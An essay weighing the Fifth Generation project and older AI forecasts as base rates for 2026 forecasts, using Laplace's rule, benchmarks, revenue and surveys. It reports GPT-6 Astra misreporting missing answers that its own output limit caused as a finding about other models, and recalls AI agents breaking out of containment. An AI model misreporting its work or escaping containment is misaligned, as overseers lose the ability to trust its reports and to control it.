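AI's successes tend to drop out of its record. Wilson recounts the computer scientist James Hendler's view that AI researchers "disowned" expert systems, which industry was using successfully, in favour of subjects where they had made less progress. If people stop calling a technology AI once it works, the field's record looks worse than it should.

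Some forecasts have also come true, but later than predicted. *AI: great expectations* (1988), a magazine column by the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks, mocked a 1949 prediction of machines that would act as stenographers, translators and psychiatrists. When he republished the column in 2025, he noted that the first two now exist. He still thought the prediction was unwarranted, because it was based on the speed of computers about a hundred billion times slower than those that eventually did these jobs.

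Brooks had also written that a Stanford professor predicted in 1962 that people would soon program computers by talking to neural networks in English. After rereading the professor's paper, Brooks admitted that he had overstated the prediction. Brooks is a careful sceptic, so his mistake suggests how easily people can make a forecast sound more foolish when they retell it.

After these corrections, most early forecasts that human-level AI would arrive soon still seem to have been wrong. But there were fewer of them than critics suggest, and most came before the Japanese project.

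### Which cases belong in the class?

The project fits into at least three classes, which lead to different conclusions. As an AI forecast, it belongs with Simon's and Good's. As a state technology project, it belongs with the Apollo moon landings, which succeeded on schedule. McCarthy objected that Apollo needed no new scientific discoveries. His objection divides state projects by the kind of problem they had to solve, and makes government funding largely irrelevant to the comparison.

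The project was also a bet on one method, logic programming. This is probably the closest match to the way LeCun uses the history, because he thinks language models are the wrong method for human-level AI. But the record of such bets is awkward for a pessimist. Neural networks disappointed their supporters in the 1960s and again after the 1980s, and anyone who had judged their future by those two attempts would not have expected them to become the basis of nearly all modern AI. Logic programming has had no similar revival.

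Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, object to treating AI as a single case. They describe it as a shifting collection of techniques, each with its own cycle of enthusiasm and disappointment. They also compared 16 published charts of AI's booms and winters. None showed a boom for the Semantic Web, an effort after 2000 to make web pages readable by reasoning programs. A critic who takes cases from such charts will miss whole episodes. A likely reason for the gaps, according to an essay in Technology's Stories, is that AI insiders wrote most of the histories, often from a narrowly American perspective.

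Pitkäranta and Hyvönen add that past inflated expectations of software agents, programs that act for a user, do "not prove anything about the future". That is true, but past cases can still provide a base rate, a starting probability that other evidence then raises or lowers.

People can also group AI forecasts in a way that assumes today's are wrong. Thoughtful Technologist's *Do LLMs Understand?*, a set of notes on a debate between LeCun and the physicist Adam Brown of Google, reports that LeCun counted three generations of false claims that human-level intelligence was imminent, in the 1950s, in the 1980s and now with language models. If the notes are accurate, the third can't count as evidence, because whether today's claims are false is still in dispute. Brown did not contest the history. He replied that five years of rapid gains showed no sign of slowing, which amounts to claiming that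 the present case is different.

### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. They show how much depends on the way people count the cases.

Laplace's rule estimates a probability from a short record by dividing the number of successes plus one by the number of cases plus two. The additions keep a short run of failures from giving a probability of zero. The rule assumes that all success rates were equally likely before any cases were observed and that, given the rate, the cases are independent.

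Suppose a critic counts five failed programmes: the Japanese project, Strategic Computing, Alvey, ESPRIT and MCC. With no successes in five cases, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next forecast comes true at (0 + 1) / (5 + 2), or 1/7. But the Japanese announcement prompted the other four programmes, so the five are not independent tests. Counting them as one case raises the chance to (0 + 1) / (1 + 2), or 1/3.

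Suppose new evidence is six times as likely if today's forecast is right than if it is wrong. This evidence multiplies the odds that the forecast is right by six. A chance of 1/7, or odds of 1 to 6, becomes 6 to 6, a chance of 1/2. A chance of 1/3, or odds of 1 to 2, becomes 6 to 2, a chance of 3/4. The table also includes a column for evidence ten times stronger and a middle count, which treats Cyc as a second case because Lenat made his own forecast about a different method.

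| How the critic counts | Starting chance | After evidence 6 times likelier | After evidence 60 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five failures | 14% | 50% | 91% |
| Two failures (Japan and Cyc) | 25% | 67% | 95% |
| One failure | 33% | 75% | 97% |

The choice of count matters a great deal when there is little other evidence, and hardly at all when the evidence is strong.

Counting all five programmes as failures favours the critic, and their common origin is only one reason. Most of them disappointed people in various ways but never tried to build general AI, so they can't be said to have failed at it. Several also met some of their aims. If even one of the five counts as a success, the starting chance doubles to 2/7, and evidence six times as likely given success raises it to about 71%.

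A better way for the critic to lengthen the list is to add the forecasts made before 1971. Muehlhauser's collection has five from the earliest AI scientists. If all five failed and were independent of one another, adding them to the Japanese case gives a starting chance of 1/8, which rises to 46% after the same evidence. It is doubtful that they were independent, since several of these men knew each other and shared the same optimism, but they were at least forecasting the right thing.

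On any of these counts, someone is overconfident if they are 95% sure of a forecast because of evidence that is only six times more likely if the forecast is true than if it is false. Someone who gives the forecast a 5% chance because of the Fifth Generation project is also overconfident, since even the longest list of failures here gives a starting probability of 1/8.

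## Whether the AI of 2025 and 2026 is a different case

A low initial probability can rise quickly with good evidence, and defenders of today's forecasts think they have it. Computers can now converse and translate, test scores are rising, customers pay for AI, and recent forecasts of its progress have often been too low. All of this is at least partly true. But the Japanese project also had a measure that kept rising, and expert systems also had customers, so the differences need a closer look.

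### The abilities promised in 1981

Ordinary software now does most of what JIPDEC's committee wanted its machines to do with language. Chatbots hold conversations, translate and take dictation. *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) puts the number of people who use AI every day in the hundreds of millions. The change is fairly recent. When Alexander graded a list of AI milestones in *Through a Glass Darkly* in 2023, he did not yet count translation at the level of a fluent amateur as achieved.

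Large language models learn language from text, without programmers supplying its rules. A model begins as billions of numbers with random values. During training, it receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The training software then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the word that actually came next more probable. After many repetitions on a vast amount of text, the model can write grammatical sentences and translate, and it has learned many of the obvious facts that Lenat's staff typed into Cyc one at a time.

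All this takes so much computing power that a single leading model can require tens of thousands of connected chips, according to the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). JIPDEC's committee was therefore right that AI needed much faster machines, but wrong that they had to be built for logical inference, since these chips do almost nothing but arithmetic.

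This makes the 1981 forecast seem to have had a reasonable goal but the wrong method and date. Even so, a forecast that comes true decades late and by a different method is no use to anyone who planned around it. Today's forecasts could have the same problem, since Yann LeCun thinks language models are also the wrong method.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to equal the best human experts in every field by 2030. Yet in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. He calls it "totally wrong" to think that today's systems could already automate all office work. If giving models these abilities requires a new discovery, McCarthy's 1983 objection still holds, because nobody can schedule a discovery.

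The gap between what AI can do and what forecasters predict is smaller now than it was for the Fifth Generation project. The Japanese planners predicted machines that would converse, based on programs that configured computer orders. Forecasters now start from machines that already converse, write software and prove theorems.

### Measured progress

Modern benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, at least grade a machine's answers, which the Japanese project's LIPS figures did not do. One benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, consists of expert-level questions from many fields. Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025 and reported a best score of 8%. In November 2026 the American company Anthropic reported 74.2% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. This is a large gain in under two years, although the scores are not strictly comparable because the newer model could use software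 tools.

Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) point out in *The Epoch Brief* that this was above the earlier trend. Some tests have almost no room left for improvement. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems.

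High benchmark scores can still mislead. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, that test makers tend to compare new models with older ones instead of with people, and that developers sometimes train models for the test. So Epoch's staff gave six models tasks from their own work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results as they would grade a colleague's. In October 2026 the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but a manager would still have rejected their work on every task or sent it back for revision.

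One of the failures was a basic error of experimental method. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models with an output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities, when its own limit had caused them.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that again none of the six met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two nearly tie on Epoch's index. If the graders used the same requirements both times, Anthropic's model gained 17 points from one version to the next.

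"None" also understates what the models can do. Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and the staff now partly automate that work. If testers remove each task once a model masters it, models will always have mastered none of the remaining tasks.

Small errors also matter more in a whole job than in a test. Suppose a report takes ten steps, and a mistake in any of them spoils it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time, with independent errors, will produce a sound report about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). At 99% per step, the figure is about 90%. So usefulness can lag behind test scores for years and then catch up quickly.

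Recent results in mathematics are harder to attribute to training for the test. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. It is one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a $1 million reward. OpenAI's system solved it in 88 hours, with no published solution to memorise. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that in 2024 a model could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition.

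The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. Both points are fair, and the difference between solving problems and asking good questions matters outside mathematics too. A computer can't check whether a research plan is worth carrying out the way it can check a proof, and Epoch's staff found the models weaker on such open-ended work.

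### Paying customers

Anthropic's revenue run rate, which extends recent revenue over a full year, was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Parekh puts OpenAI's at about $70 billion. Anthropic takes in as much as the Fifth Generation project's whole budget, about $327 million, in a day and a half, or in less than a week if the budget is adjusted for inflation.

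Who pays matters more than how much they pay. MITI paid in advance for machines that hardly anyone wanted once they existed, while customers of AI companies can try the product and cancel. Their spending is good evidence that AI is useful now, but much weaker evidence that it will reach human level, since companies also paid for expert systems in 1983, a few years before enthusiasm for them collapsed.

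Part of the industry's spending depends on a forecast that revenue will grow. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030. At October's rate, it would take in only about $340 billion by then, so its revenue has to keep growing just to cover these commitments. That growth is plausible. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculates that the two companies' combined revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew another 3.5 times by August 2026. But if growth stopped, the disappointment would cost far more than Japan's did.

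The effect on the wider economy is much harder to find. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, describes the signs of higher productivity as "debatable and not large". He also estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. These estimates cover only the effects of spending and higher share prices, not productivity, so they don't measure how useful AI is. They are small mainly because most of the equipment comes from abroad.

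In July 2026 he told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that AI might have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. He expected yearly productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5%, not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. Over ten years, 2.5% growth would raise output per hour by 28%, and 10% growth would raise it by 159%. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD told the same outlet that he saw no AI miracle in the data. Carollo and colleagues also found only small effects on productivity so far, though they think large and lasting ones are likely.

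Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the Council's staff of 35 did when he ran it. He thinks the national figures are weak because most firms have barely started to use AI, though perhaps a tenth have worked out how to gain a lot from it. The figures are therefore evidence against the claim that AI has already transformed the economy, but much weaker evidence against a forecast for 2030, because slow adoption would produce the same figures.

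### The record of recent forecasters

In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews criticised a group of charity-minded researchers and donors for worrying about advanced AI, which did not yet exist. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews now says he was wrong. He notes that two analysts from that circle, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, made very accurate predictions at the end of 2024 about AI in 2025, and that their main error was underestimating AI companies' revenue. In 2024 another forecaster, Leopold Aschenbrenner, projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026. Actual investment is on course to reach $650 billion to $700 billion.

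Matthews picked these forecasters after they had succeeded, which is the reverse of quoting only Herbert Simon's failed predictions. He also works for a grant-maker that funds research on the risks of AI. He does mention a counterexample, the Extropians, a group of futurists whose predictions went badly wrong.

Surveys avoid the problem of picking out the successful forecasts in hindsight. Katja Grace asked AI researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, surveying 352 of them in 2016 and about 740 in 2022. Alexander graded both sets of answers in 2023, and later events have settled a few more of the forecasts.

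| Milestone | Median forecast in 2016 | Median forecast in 2022 | When AI reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | by 2026 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 | 2027 | not by late 2026 |

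The forecasts researchers made in 2016 looked impressive when Alexander graded them, with six milestones arriving later than expected and six earlier. Their record now looks more uneven, since the forecast for theorems was about forty years too late and the one for laundry is already at least five years too early.

Alexander judged the 2022 group much more harshly, because nine milestones had come sooner than it expected and none later. This count is unfair because the earliest median date the group gave was 2024, so by 2023 no milestone could have been late, and any already reached had to count as early.

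A better reason to call the group too cautious is that it had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon. If its estimates had been accurate, at most about three of the 32 should have arrived despite such low odds. But AI had already reached several milestones before the survey began, which suggests that some respondents answered carelessly or were poorly informed.

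Forecasters who compete for prizes have more reason to be careful. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) scored forecasts on 69 questions from a contest on the forecasting website Metaculus. The forecasts underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and of research publications. Overall, they showed no bias in either direction and only narrowly beat chance. "Too cautious" therefore fits forecasts of benchmark scores better than forecasts about AI in general.

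Prieto found no strong evidence that forecasts made about two years ahead were less accurate than those made less than a year ahead. Forecasts for 2030 look much further ahead, and those for 2040 further still. The Japanese engineers met their speed targets, but the project's long-range forecast failed. Most of today's successful short-term forecasts extend trends in revenue, investment or test scores, which do not reveal obstacles that AI has yet to meet.

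The researchers' long-range forecasts also changed with the wording of the question. In 2016 their median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061. When Grace asked about every occupation instead of every task, the median was 2138.

Some recent events do bear on long-range forecasts, because sceptics named them in advance as signs they would take seriously. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that he and many of his colleagues used to say the time to panic about AI taking over the world would come when AI agents broke out of containment and solved major mathematics problems, even the Millennium Prize problems. Both have now happened. Aaronson is relying on memory rather than a written record, but anyone who did hold that view should now change their estimate a good deal.

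### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Informed people's AI forecasts still differ by more than a decade. In November, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid progress, and Erdil is a researcher at Google DeepMind. The table compares their views with Patel's.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
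|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | full automation of AI research | slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | a runaway improvement in AI that takes it past every human expert | more than 50% before 2029 |
| Patel | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | within a couple of years |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | by 2030 |
| Erdil | a runaway improvement in AI that takes it past every human expert | about 20% before 2029 |
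| Erdil | full automation | median of 2040 |

In an earlier interview on the Limitless Podcast, Patel gave a 60% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2040, and earlier in 2026 he would still have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind over three months, largely because of the results in mathematics. This could be a proper response to strong evidence, but a forecast that changes so much so quickly could also change back.

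The three disagree mainly about a feedback loop in which better AI finds better ways to train AI, even with a fixed supply of chips. If each round of improvement makes possible another round half as large, the gains add up to no more than twice the first one. If each round is slightly larger than the last, progress keeps speeding up until something else stops it, such as a shortage of chips. Kokotajlo thinks the second case is more likely than not, while Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to give it a high probability.

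There is good evidence that AI already speeds up AI research. Patel cites METR, an independent group that spent three months inside Anthropic. METR concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. This shows that the feedback loop exists, but not whether later speedups will be larger or smaller than earlier ones.

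Patel expects AI research to follow the same course as mathematics, because a company can test whether a new training method produces a better model. That is plausible for many small improvements. But GPT-6 Astra's failed pilot experiment also produced a clear number, and the model's conclusion from it was wrong.

Events in 2027 may not settle the matter. Erdil expects AI that year to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Both could happen without changing his median of 2040.

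The Japanese precedent counts most against Patel's forecast. Like the 1981 plan, it extrapolates from real success at some tasks to much wider ability by a set date, and it relies on a process that nobody has yet seen completed. Kokotajlo names an even earlier date but gives it odds only a little better than even, which is hardly a confident forecast. The precedent is a reason to lower those odds somewhat, but not to near zero. Erdil's forecast needs the least correction because it leaves half the probability for dates after 2040. He and Kokotajlo agreed that the difference between 20% and something over 50% was not huge, and that even 20% was high enough to require a serious plan.
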